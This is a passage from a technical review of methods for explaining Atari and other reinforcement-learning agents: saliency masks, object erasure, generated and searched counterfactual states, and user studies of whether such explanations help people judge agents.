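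The clearest example of a plausible map with a misleading interpretation comes from *Pong*, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary image-based agents with agents whose decisions a person can read. The readable agents receive a list of objects and their positions, compute relations such as distances, and choose an action with a decision tree.

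The tree for *Pong* compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This strategy works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball is above 0.99. An agent that copies the opponent's height will usually be in the right place.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. In a second version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle no longer indicates where the ball is going. *Pong* scores range from −21 to 21. *HackAtari* reports that an image-based agent trained with PPO fell from 16.0 in the normal game to −12.6 in this version. A PPO agent trained on this version reached 18.1, so the changed game can still be played well.

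Saliency maps of the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. A learned mask might well have marked the same three objects. Erasing the opponent's paddle would probably have changed the agent's action, but that would also have looked like sensible play, because a good player watches the opponent's paddle to aim past it.

Erasing the ball would have been more informative. If the agent's action rarely changed without the ball but often changed without the opponent's paddle, the agent would almost certainly not be following the ball. But the ball and the paddle are nearly always at the same height, so an agent might use either one, and erasing only one might change nothing. A better test would leave the ball near the top and redraw the opponent's paddle near the bottom. An agent that moved down, away from the ball, would be following the paddle.

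A pixel edit could thus have exposed the problem if someone had thought of the right one. Delfosse and colleagues got the idea from the decision tree, but maps can also suggest such ideas. Greydanus and colleagues had suspected from their maps that a *Pong* agent had overfitted to its opponent, although they thought it had learned a precise series of moves. Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims that nobody had tested experimentally.

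The evidence is strongest for the readable agent, because we can read the rule it uses from its tree. The image-based agents' low scores could partly come from unfamiliar combinations of positions. Redrawing the paddle in single frames would help, since it would show which way the agent moves, while the scores show only that it loses.

*HackAtari* also describes CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin they were supposed to collect. An erasure test might detect this. If the agent kept running after the coin was erased, that would be a warning that the coin was not its goal. Moving the coin and letting the agent play would confirm it.

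### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded HackAtari to more than 200 variations and looked in other games for cases like the *Pong* agent. They reason that an agent may do badly in a harder game because the game is harder, but that a lower score in an easier game shows that it had relied on shortcuts.

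To check that the games were easier, they had about 130 people play one of 15 games and then a variation of it. People's scores rose on 13 of them, fell slightly on one and fell clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man* with a different maze. Most agents did much worse. These are typical scores for agents trained with PPO and with IMPALA, another standard algorithm, before and after some of the changes:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
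|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to an agent that acts at random. With M for the agent's score and R for the random agent's, it is

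$$\text{Change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

If random play scores about −20 in both versions of *Pong*, the PPO agent's margin over random play falls from 38 points to 5, a change of −87 per cent. IMPALA's change is only about −10 per cent, so *Pong* agents differ in how much they depend on the opponent's paddle. But IMPALA still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

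The results show convincingly that high scores in the original game do not carry over to variations of it, but they are weaker evidence that the agents rely on shortcuts. People always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played it, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. An agent may also fail because the screen is unfamiliar, even if it had been using the right objects. In *Breakout*, for example, making the bricks red did not hurt the PPO agent's play, but making the paddle and ball red ruined it. The agent probably recognises these objects partly by their colour or brightness, which is different from using the wrong object.

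A mask for that agent could correctly mark the ball, and erasing the ball could change the action as expected, but neither result would reveal this weakness. Recolouring the ball, which requires only a pixel edit, would expose the weakness.

In *Freeway*, a chicken has to cross a road. Suppose that a mask marks a car close to the chicken and that erasing the car changes the agent's action from waiting to walking. An agent that has learned to avoid cars would pass this test, but so would one that has learned to wait until a nearby car has moved on. Under the second rule, the agent would wait indefinitely next to a parked car. If the PPO agent learned that rule, it would explain why its score fell from 31 crossings to 8, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

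*Kangaroo* raises a different problem. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. Trained agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which according to *HackAtari* earns 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the game's manual. Removing the monkeys takes away the agent's main source of reward. A score of 0 then shows that the agent never learned to rescue the joey, but punching monkeys was a good way to earn the reward it was trained on. PPO agents trained without monkeys also scored 0 in the *HackAtari* experiments, so removing the monkeys doesn't make the game easy to learn either.

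If a mask marked a monkey and erasing the monkey stopped the punch, both results would be correct. But they would fit a kangaroo that punches to clear her way to the joey and one that never leaves the bottom floor equally well. A rollout of the unedited game would distinguish the two within a minute.

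## How do other counterfactual explanations compare?

Erasing a marked object only removes things from the screen. It can't move the opponent's paddle away from the ball, which could have exposed the *Pong* agent's shortcut. It also can't add an enemy, so it can't show what would have made Mario jump right if that depends on an enemy that isn't there. Other methods start from an action the agent did not take and find or generate a state in which it would take that action. Most of them train a network to draw the state, while one searches the game for a real situation. Two related methods change the policy or the action instead of the state.

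### Redrawing the frame from a code

Olson and colleagues divide the agent's network into two parts. The first, A, condenses the input into a code z of 256 numbers, and the second turns z into action probabilities π(z). They then train two new networks. An encoder E compresses the current frame to 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities.

A third network, the discriminator, tries to predict the action probabilities from E(s), and training pushes the encoder to make this impossible. If G were trained only to reproduce frames, it would ignore the probabilities, because E(s) could hold everything it needs. With the discriminator, G must use the probabilities to draw anything in the frame that is related to the choice of action. For Mario, E(s) might record the sky and the pipe, while a high probability of "left" would make G draw a Piranha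 Plant.

The simplest way to get a counterfactual frame would be to keep E(s) and give G a probability of 1 for "jump right". But the agent never produces such extreme probabilities, and Olson and colleagues expected unrealistic images. They instead look for a new code close to the agent's original one. Another pair of networks, E_w and D_w, translates z into a code z_w of 128 numbers and back, and is trained so that small movements in z_w lead to plausible values of z. The search then minimises

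$$\lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\big)$$

The first term keeps the new code near the original, and the second falls as the desired action a′ becomes more probable. G then generates a frame from E(s) and the new action probabilities.

This search continues after a′ becomes the most probable action. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the second term by 3.9, while the first term can be at most 4 because E_w gives every code a length of 1. The search may therefore make a very large change to increase the agent's certainty, although a counterfactual state is defined by the smallest change that flips the action.

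A more serious problem is that the search finds a code that leads to action a′, but the explanation is a picture, and the training doesn't require the agent to choose a′ when it receives that picture.

Olson and colleagues show several edits that erasure can't make. In *Seaquest*, adding an enemy on the left makes the submarine turn round and fire. In *Q\*bert*, where the player hops between cubes to change their colour, recolouring a cube as already visited makes the agent hop in another direction. But in *Crazy Climber*, the edit removes an enemy above the player, which makes the agent climb. Erasing a marked enemy would have tested the same thing.

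Small objects are hard to draw because they contribute little to the average error over a frame. A generator can copy the background, leave out a bullet and still have a low error. To prevent this, Olson and colleagues ignore errors of up to two brightness levels, so that thousands of nearly correct background pixels don't outweigh a few wrong ones.

They did not report how often their images change the agent's action. They consider the probability of a′ misleading because it can be high for images that people immediately recognise as fake and for images with imperceptible changes. That is a good reason not to rely on the probability alone, but an image that leaves the action unchanged isn't a counterfactual state. For their evaluation, people rated the realism of *Space Invaders* images from 1 to 6. The generated images averaged 4.00 and real frames 4.97.

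A baseline method searched 25 million recorded frames for those where the agent had acted differently, and picked the one whose code z was closest to the original's. The result was always a genuine frame, but it sometimes had many more or fewer enemies than the original, or came from just after the game had restarted, so it was hard to tell which difference had changed the agent's action.

### Translating one action into another

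*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler approach based on image translation. Image-translation networks can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the field behind it. *GANterfactual-RL* treats each action as a category of image, as horses and zebras are in that example. All frames where Mario goes left form one category, all frames where he jumps right form another, and the network learns to translate between them.

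It uses an existing design called StarGAN, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. The discriminator has two tasks: to tell real frames from generated ones, and to predict which action the agent took in a frame. The generator receives a frame s and a desired action a′, and its loss is

$$L_G = L_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))\big] + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1$$

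L_adv falls when the discriminator classifies the generated frame as real. The second term falls when the discriminator assigns that frame to a′. The third term compares the original frame with the one the generator produces when it translates its result back to the original action a. If the generator removed a plant to get "jump right", it has to put the plant back in the same place to get "left". This discourages unnecessary changes, though a generator could also keep the term low by leaving a faint trace of the plant and using it to restore the plant.

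This loss does not use the agent itself. D_cls learns to imitate the agent from recorded frames and actions, so the method needs no access to the agent's network. The disadvantage is that the generator learns from D_cls, so the real agent may not change its action when the imitation is wrong.

Huber and colleagues call the share of generated frames that make the real agent choose a′ validity. They tested three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents trained with different rewards, and two *Space Invaders* agents from the work of Olson and colleagues, one of which couldn't see its own ship. These are their results in per cent:

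| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Colour values left unchanged by GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, standard reward | 59 | 28 | 73 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49 | 20 | 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46 | 20 | 45 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70 | 18 | 97 |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 53 | 17 | 96 |

If each action were requested equally often, an agent whose response did not depend on the request would match it 20 per cent of the time in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where agents have five actions, and 17 per cent in *Space Invaders*, where they have six. Olson's method does hardly better than that in four of the five rows. GANterfactual-RL does clearly better, but still fails in 30 to 54 per cent of cases.

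To prepare the training data, Huber and colleagues removed duplicate frames and balanced the number of frames for each action, since an agent might go left a hundred times as often as it stands still. Without these and their other preparation steps, validity for the first agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

Another measure is proximity, which is 1 minus the average change in brightness as a fraction of 255. GANterfactual-RL scores between 0.995 and 0.998, but these high scores don't show that few pixels changed. Erasing a 400-pixel plant from a Mario frame of 61,440 pixels, and so changing each of those 400 pixels by 80 brightness levels, would also score 0.998. That edit would leave 99.3 per cent of the pixels the same, whereas for the first *Ms. Pac-Man* agent the generator changes 27 per cent of the colour values, by an average of about three levels.

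People would hardly notice most changes that small, but the agent may respond to them. A viewer who sees that a ghost has disappeared could conclude that its removal changed the agent's action, when a faint pattern elsewhere caused the change. One could check this by undoing every change of fewer than, say, ten levels and running the agent again. If the agent returns to its original action, the visible edit wasn't enough to change the action on its own.

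Another problem is that the agent's edited input shows no motion. GANterfactual-RL generates only the latest frame, and Huber and colleagues copy it four times to fill the input, so an approaching ghost looks the same as a retreating one. The agent chose its original action on frames that did show motion, so freezing the scene might change the action even without an edit. Running the agent on four copies of the unedited frame would show how often this happens.

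### Steering the generator with a saliency map

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) addresses the motion problem by generating all four frames. Its method is also the closest to a mask-based test, because it uses a saliency map to decide where the image should change. Eigen-CAM, an existing method, computes the map from the network's internal activity.

Their generator produces new content C and an attention layer Att with values from 0 to 1, and combines them with the original state:

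$$s' = s \odot (1 - Att) + C \odot Att$$

VisionMask builds its leftover states with the same mixture, using its mask in place of the attention layer and its filler in place of the content. Unlike the filler, the content comes from a network that adapts it to each frame, so it can add a car to an empty stretch of road.

Two of the generator's losses are particularly relevant:

$$L_{cls} = -\log \pi(a' \mid s'), \qquad L_{fuse} = \lVert (s - s') \odot (1 - m) \rVert_1$$

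L_cls uses the agent itself, whereas GANterfactual-RL relies on an imitation. L_fuse penalises changes outside the salient area. Another loss trains the generator to predict the saliency map of the state it generates, and a final one trains it to translate that state back to the original, as in GANterfactual-RL. The printed total loss omits this last term, although Samadi and colleagues list a weight for it.

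L_cls rewards the generator for making the agent choose a′, so validity partly measures whether training worked, as VisionMask's masked accuracy does. The generator could also learn patterns that trigger an action for no good reason, just as an explainer could learn to signal "left" with a scrap of cloud. GANterfactual-RL never trains on the agent's response to its images, so its validity scores are lower but more independent.

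Samadi and colleagues tested three methods on agents trained with three standard algorithms. Each cell gives the range over the three agents in per cent:

| Environment | Validity, SAFE-RL | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson's method | Pixels changed by SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99–100 | 74–78 | 81–100 | 49–58 |
| Roundabout | 60–100 | 28–82 | training failed | 45–48 |
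| Pong | 94–100 | 66–85 | 71–96 | 56–61 |
| Space Invaders | 46–57 | 30–35 | 71–100 | 14–20 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 39–43 | 25–41 | 76–100 | 56–57 |

SAFE-RL beats GANterfactual-RL for every agent in every environment. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, however, it fails more often than it succeeds, and its lead is as small as 2 points for one agent. It changes about half of the pixels in most environments, so its edits are far larger than a typical erasure even though they are restricted to salient areas.

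The scores for Olson's method are puzzling, since Huber and colleagues measured only 17 to 28 per cent. The agents and settings differ, but more importantly, Samadi and colleagues found that the generator had overfitted in *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man* and kept drawing the same scenes. A generator that memorised one convincing frame for each action and ignored its input could reach 100 per cent validity, but it would explain nothing about the input frame. The scoring may also differ, because Samadi and colleagues write that users can't choose the alternative action in Olson's method, although a′ is an input to its search.

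Samadi and colleagues also trained versions of SAFE-RL without some of its losses, for one of the highway agents:

| Losses used | Validity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fuse nor saliency prediction | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| Saliency prediction only | 94.5 | 77.1 |
| Fuse only | 81.4 | 55.5 |
| Both | 100 | 57.9 |

L_fuse makes the edits smaller, and predicting the saliency map accounts for most of the gain in validity. This is fairly good evidence that both losses are useful, but it doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because penalising changes outside any fixed area would probably make the edits smaller too. There is no comparison with a version whose map highlights a random area of the same size.

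In the highway examples, SAFE-RL's generator adds cars to the scene, which erasure can't do. The agent originally accelerates. To make it change to the left lane, SAFE-RL adds cars in front and on the right. To make it slow down, it adds cars in every lane. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the agent's policy is rational. The case where the agent keeps its speed is weaker evidence, because the car is already at top speed and the agent rates "faster" and "idle" equally, so almost any edit might have changed its choice.

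### How generated images go wrong

A generator can move, add or remove anything, including things it should leave alone. In one *Seaquest* example from Olson and colleagues, the generated frame contains two submarines, although no training frame did. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* example of a 2025 survey, one of the generated images has no Ms. Pac-Man, so it is hard to say what the agent's chosen direction refers to. A program could catch both errors by counting the players in each generated frame and rejecting any frame that doesn't have exactly one.

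Other mistakes are harder to catch automatically. Samadi and colleagues found that GANterfactual-RL moved cars off the road. In *Pong*, Olson's method drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. Any of these changes could have flipped the action, so the viewer would have to guess which one did.

Their figures for GANterfactual-RL on the roundabout look even stranger. The method changes 100 per cent of the pixels, but the average change is less than a tenth of SAFE-RL's for every agent, and about a hundredth for one. For two of the three agents, this still produces the requested action in 73 and 82 per cent of cases. A difference in scale or a recording error seems more likely than the generator having found an almost invisible pattern that controls the agent, because Samadi and colleagues also describe cars that visibly fade or move in these images.

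Requiring counterfactual images to look realistic can also hide what the agent relies on. For the *Pong* agent that follows the opponent's paddle, the smallest edit that changes its action would move only the paddle. A discriminator would classify the resulting image as fake, because the paddle and the ball are rarely at different heights in real frames. A generator trained for realism would tend to move both, and the viewer would reasonably assume that the agent was following the ball.

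### Searching the game for a reachable state

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for counterfactual states in the simulator instead of drawing them. Starting from the current state, the program tries sequences of actions until it reaches a state where the agent would choose the desired action. For example, it might find that if Mario waits a second, the plant withdraws and he jumps right.

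The program scores a sequence of actions A by three quantities:

- *Reachability* is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- *Fidelity* is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take all of these actions itself.
- *Stochastic uncertainty* is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end, given that the game may have random events.

Lower values are better for all three. If the agent would take three actions with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the fidelity score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Without this score, the program could explain an agent's behaviour using a sequence of actions that the agent would never take. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that needs a key and prefers the blue one. Telling a user that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key would be true but misleading.

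The search builds a tree, with the current state at the root and a branch for each action. At each step, it expands a promising state by trying every action there, then updates the scores of the states that led to it. It chooses which state to expand using a formula that balances high-scoring branches against barely explored ones. After 300 steps, it discards all states where the agent wouldn't choose a′ and returns the best of the rest.

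Gajcin and Dusparic compared this with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it while trees and walls regrow in between. In the other, *Frozen Lake*, it crosses a partly icy grid to reach a goal. They also tested agents that had received only a tenth of the training. All figures are percentages:

| Task and agent | RACCER finds a state | GANterfactual-RL's state is valid | GANterfactual-RL's state is realistic |
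|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon, fully trained | 75 | 58 | 76 |
| Frozen Lake, fully trained | 81 | 46 | 100 |
| Dragon, partly trained | 78 | 55 | 47 |
| Frozen Lake, partly trained | 44 | 20 | 100 |

Every state that RACCER finds is valid and realistic, so the first column also gives its overall success rate. RACCER does best in every row, though GANterfactual-RL was designed for images and was given grid features here.

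RACCER's failures can also be informative, because some occur when the agent would never take the requested action. For the fully trained agent in the dragon task, RACCER found no answer in 123 of 500 cases. In 80 of those, the agent would never take the requested action, for example moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. A generator would still produce an output in such cases. In *Frozen Lake*, 72 of 77 failures were of this kind. The other five are 1.25 per cent of the 400 cases, which the paper misprints as 0.0125 per cent.

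However, a reachable state may differ from the original in many ways at once. After Mario has waited for the plant, the enemies have moved and the timer has run down. The viewer learns when he would jump right, but can't tell which change was responsible. Erasing only the plant is a better test of whether the plant affects his choice, because nothing else changes.

The search may also be too shallow for Mario. With seven actions, 300 expansions produce at most 2,100 states, fewer than the 2,401 possible four-action sequences. If Mario acts every four frames, four actions last about a quarter of a second. The search concentrates on promising branches and can go deeper on some, but finding a situation several seconds away would take luck or far more expansions.

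*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* introduces EARL, a software library that includes GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER, and times them on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. Each state has 38 features, such as the number of bicycles at a station. GANterfactual-RL needed many hours of training but then produced each answer in under a millisecond. The original RACCER took 191 seconds per answer, and a version that replaces the tree search with an evolutionary search took 35. The third version took 71 seconds and looks for different past actions that would have led to another decision now.

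All of RACCER's counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 82 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's, but "plausible" means only that they satisfy three rules about station capacity. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of the states. The requirement was weak, because any change to the agent's choice of source, destination or number of bicycles counted as a new action, even moving four bicycles instead of five.

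### Changing the policy or the action

COUNTERPOL, the method in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* that alters a policy to reach a target return, searches for

$$\pi_{cf} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \lvert J_\pi - R_{target} \rvert + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$$

J is the policy's average return, R_target is the return a person asks for, and π₀ is the original policy. The program runs the current policy for a few episodes to estimate J, then adjusts the policy to lower the sum in the formula.

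The second term often kept the policy from reaching the target, so the program replaces π₀ with the latest policy after every few updates. Each stage stays close to the one before, but many small steps can add up to a large change. The final policy meets the target, but a smaller change might have met it too.

COUNTERPOL reliably reached its targets in three simple control tasks. In one, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the program started from an average return of 368 and came within about 5 points of targets of 50, 250 and 450. It needed an average of 108 stages for the target of 50, 1,340 for 250 and 69 for 450, so even a moderate reduction in performance can take many stages.

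The most useful results are videos of the altered policies. A spacecraft-landing agent with an average return of 50 started slowly, then dropped fast and landed near the right-hand flag. The policy altered to target a return of 100 descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags, while the one altered to target 0 fell freely and landed outside them. This suggests what is wrong with the original policy, though other policies with the same return might land differently.

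If the target is the highest possible return, J can never exceed it, so minimising the distance to the target is the same as maximising J. The search then becomes ordinary training with a limit on the size of each update, as in PPO and similar algorithms, and the "explanation" it produces is a better-trained agent.

One could train a policy that finishes more levels than the agent and check whether it also goes left beside the plant in the Mario frame. If it does, going left there probably isn't one of the agent's main weaknesses. But the test wouldn't show whether either policy responds to the plant.

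Kim and colleagues change the action instead. They use world models, networks that predict the next state after a given action. Suppose a player of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game stands still as a cactus approaches. An ordinary world model can predict what would follow a jump, but it may also predict a different obstacle, because obstacles are random. A counterfactual world model keeps the cactus that actually appeared.

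The next state is x_{i+1} = f(x_i, a_i, u_i), where u_i represents all the randomness. The model has to infer u_i from what happened, then apply f with the same u_i and a different action. Kim and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They run it backwards to find the noise that would have produced the observed frame, then run it forwards from that noise with "jump" in place of "stand". The average pixel error on the obstacles was 2.34, compared with 9.57 for the ordinary world model.

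Agents trained with the counterfactual model collided with 3.8 per cent of obstacles, compared with 7.9 per cent for agents trained with the ordinary model, although the second figure varied widely between runs. The counterfactual model might also help explain an agent's behaviour by producing videos like those of Amitai and colleagues, which show where the agent's second-best action leads. It would need only a recording instead of a simulator.

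### Have diffusion models been used to flip an agent's action?

Researchers already use diffusion models to create counterfactual images for classifiers, as in *MaskDiME* (2026), but agents appear to have received much less attention. Samadi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that generative models, including diffusion models, had not been well investigated for agents, and none of the four methods in EARL, released in 2026, uses diffusion. The model by Kim and colleagues is the closest case, but it changes what the agent does and then predicts the outcome.

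Adapting it would be fairly simple in principle. One could train a diffusion model on recorded Mario frames, each labelled with the agent's action. To edit a frame where Mario goes left, the program would recover the frame's noise and generate the frame again with the label "jump right". This would be GANterfactual-RL with a different kind of generator, and it would have the same weakness unless the edited frames were also tested on the agent. It might produce sharper images, but only a test could show whether it changes the agent's action more often.

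### Which method answers which question?

The percentages in this table come from several experiments with different agents and environments, so small differences between rows mean little unless both figures come from the same experiment.

| Method | Does the action change? | Size of the edit | Realistic? | Reachable? | Access and training | Can it add or move objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
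| Erasing objects marked by VisionMask | Sometimes; no overall rate published | Often under 1% of pixels | Depends on the filler | Sometimes | Agent's network, recorded play, a trained explainer | No |
| Nearest recorded frame | Yes, by selection | Often large | Yes | Yes | Agent's internal code, many recorded frames | Yes, often with other changes |
| Olson and colleagues | 17–28% in one evaluation, 71–100% in another | From a few per cent of pixels to nearly all | Often, with some duplicated objects | Not guaranteed | Agent's network, recorded play, several trained networks | Yes |
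| GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues | 46–70% in their own tests | 3–55% of colour values | Often, with visible artefacts | Not guaranteed | Recorded play, a trained generator | Yes |
| SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues | 39–100% | 14–61% of pixels | Often | Not guaranteed | Agent's network, saliency maps, a trained generator | Yes |
| RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic | Yes, when it finds a state (44–81% of cases) | Few features in grid worlds | Yes | Yes, from the current state | Simulator, agent's action values | Only as the game allows |
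| COUNTERPOL | Possibly, with a new policy | State unchanged | Not applicable | Not applicable | Simulator, further training of the policy | No |
| Counterfactual world model, Kim and colleagues | The experimenter changes it | Only what follows from the action | Mostly | Not guaranteed | Recorded play, a trained world model | Only as a result of the action |

The generators' percentages also use a stricter test than a flip rate for erasure would. A generator succeeds only if the agent takes one particular action, whereas erasing a plant counts as a flip if the agent takes any new action. A fair comparison would use the same agent and the same 1,000 frames, and count both changes to a target action and changes to any new action. It would also need a control for the generators, such as redrawing each frame with the agent's original action as the target. If the agent's action still changed in,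 say, 20 per cent of frames, the drawing process itself would be disturbing the agent.

Erasure is better for testing the effect of one visible object, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. To test an object that isn't in the frame, an experimenter who already suspects that a Goomba matters can copy its pixels from another frame and paste them in front of Mario. A generator is most useful when nobody knows which edit to try. RACCER is better suited to giving advice about what to do next, if a simulator is available and the user can wait.

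The methods can also be combined. SAFE-RL adds cars in front and on the right to make the highway agent move left, but its image doesn't show whether both are necessary. Erasing the cars one at a time would show this. If the agent still moves left with only the front car, the car on the right was unnecessary, and the simpler explanation is that the agent changes lanes when the road ahead is blocked.

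## Do these explanations help people predict or judge an agent?

An explanation can be right about an agent and still leave a person unable to predict what the agent will do next, so its usefulness has to be tested on people. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine state-action pairs from *Super Mario Bros*, *Enduro* and *Seaquest*, each with VisionMask's map. They report that over 89 per cent found the maps helpful, and conclude that VisionMask significantly improves people's understanding of agents.

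Participants only answered yes or no. According to the appendix, they judged whether the map matched their own understanding and seemed reasonable. Neither answer could be wrong, so this measures opinion. Zuo and colleagues describe no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have said yes to any map that highlighted Mario and the nearest enemy. The study also tested only the masks, so nobody saw a frame with the Piranha Plant erased or learned how the agent's action changed.

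The question may even favour the wrong masks. For the *Pong* agent that follows its opponent's paddle, a faithful mask would mark that paddle and might leave out the ball. Many people would answer no to this mask and yes to one that wrongly marked the ball. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of agents, warns that relying too much on human ratings can favour persuasive explanations over transparent ones.

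### Spotting the flawed agent

In two studies, researchers who knew the right answer asked people to judge agents. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two *Breakout* agents, the one that had learned to use hint pixels and the control agent with random hints. The students said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

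Olson and colleagues tested 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. Everyone watched two *Space Invaders* agents, one of which could not see its own ship, and said which was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 frames, each with a counterfactual state, and answered again. Half of them saw generated states and the other half saw the nearest recorded frames. These are the answers before and after the explanations, in per cent:

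| Explanation | Right | Wrong | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (Greydanus) | 35.5 → 58.1 | 48.4 → 25.8 | 16.1 → 16.1 |
| Generated states (Olson) | 57 → 90 | 33 → 7 | 10 → 3 |
| Nearest recorded frames (Olson) | 63 → 47 | 30 → 30 | 7 → 23 |

The saliency maps increased the number of right answers from 11 to 18. Some of the increase could come from watching the videos twice, but students generally said they switched after seeing the overfitted agent attend to "the green dots", which were the hint pixels. This was a fairly easy case, because a sensible player would have no reason to look at a row of dots at the top of the screen.

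Greydanus and colleagues also asked participants what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. With maps, 67.7 per cent correctly named the hint pixels for the overfitted agent. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9 per cent without maps to 32.3 per cent with them, perhaps because the maps also highlighted the paddle and the bricks. We can't tell whether the ball was the right answer, since nobody knows which object the control agent relied on most.

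The generated states in Olson's study helped a lot. Before seeing them, nobody in that group could say what was wrong with the flawed agent, and afterwards 60 per cent could. The recorded frames seem to have confused people, since five fewer participants identified the flawed agent and five more couldn't tell which it was. Yet all 60 participants across the two groups called their explanation useful.

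Olson and colleagues write that both kinds of explanation significantly improved identification, which contradicts their own table. They give a p-value of 0.0009 for the recorded frames. A chi-square test that treats the first answers as the expected counts gives almost exactly this value:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} = 13.8, \qquad p = 0.001$$

The terms are for wrong, right and "can't tell" answers. If they used this test, it detected a change in the answers, mostly the rise in "can't tell", and they mistook this change for an improvement.

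It is also a little strange that the generated states helped participants, because in tests by Huber and colleagues on the same two agents, such states mostly failed to produce the intended action. So participants were probably reasoning from many false counterfactuals. They could still find the flaw because the generator never moved the flawed agent's ship. An image can thus help people notice that an agent ignores an object, even if it doesn't correctly show what would change the agent's action.

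### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Huber and colleagues used a harder task with their three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, which were trained on different rewards. Participants saw five frames for each agent and chose up to two of six objects that mattered most to its strategy. For each agent, they got a point if they chose the right object, either alone or with Ms. Pac-Man. The maximum was 3 points, and picking one or two objects at random would earn about 0.29 on average.

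The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.80 points. The 28 who saw states from Olson's method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw states from GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than each of the other two.

Each group started with 30 people. Huber and colleagues excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with Olson's method and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was not looking at any counterfactuals, which couldn't apply to the control group because it had none. This may have removed careless people from only the other two groups. But the exclusions don't explain the whole difference, because the GANterfactual-RL group would still have averaged 1.27 if all seven had been kept and scored zero.

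Despite this improvement, neither kind of counterfactual made a significant difference to how well participants chose an agent for a job. Participants compared pairs of agents and said which would score more points and which would survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this task also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, though people often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

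Participants' satisfaction did not match their scores either. After the strategy task, the control group rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for the group with Olson's method, even though the control group had understood less. The GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied than the others. Some participants complained about visual artefacts in the generated frames.

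Saliency maps have done worse on tasks like these. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding maps to a selection of important frames did not help people understand the agents' strategies or choose between the agents.

### Feeling sure and being right

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured confidence and accuracy together. They trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose lives as fast as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its decision in one frame. Everyone answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. "Confident" in this table includes "very confident":

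| Explanation | Right answers | Answers given confidently | Right when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

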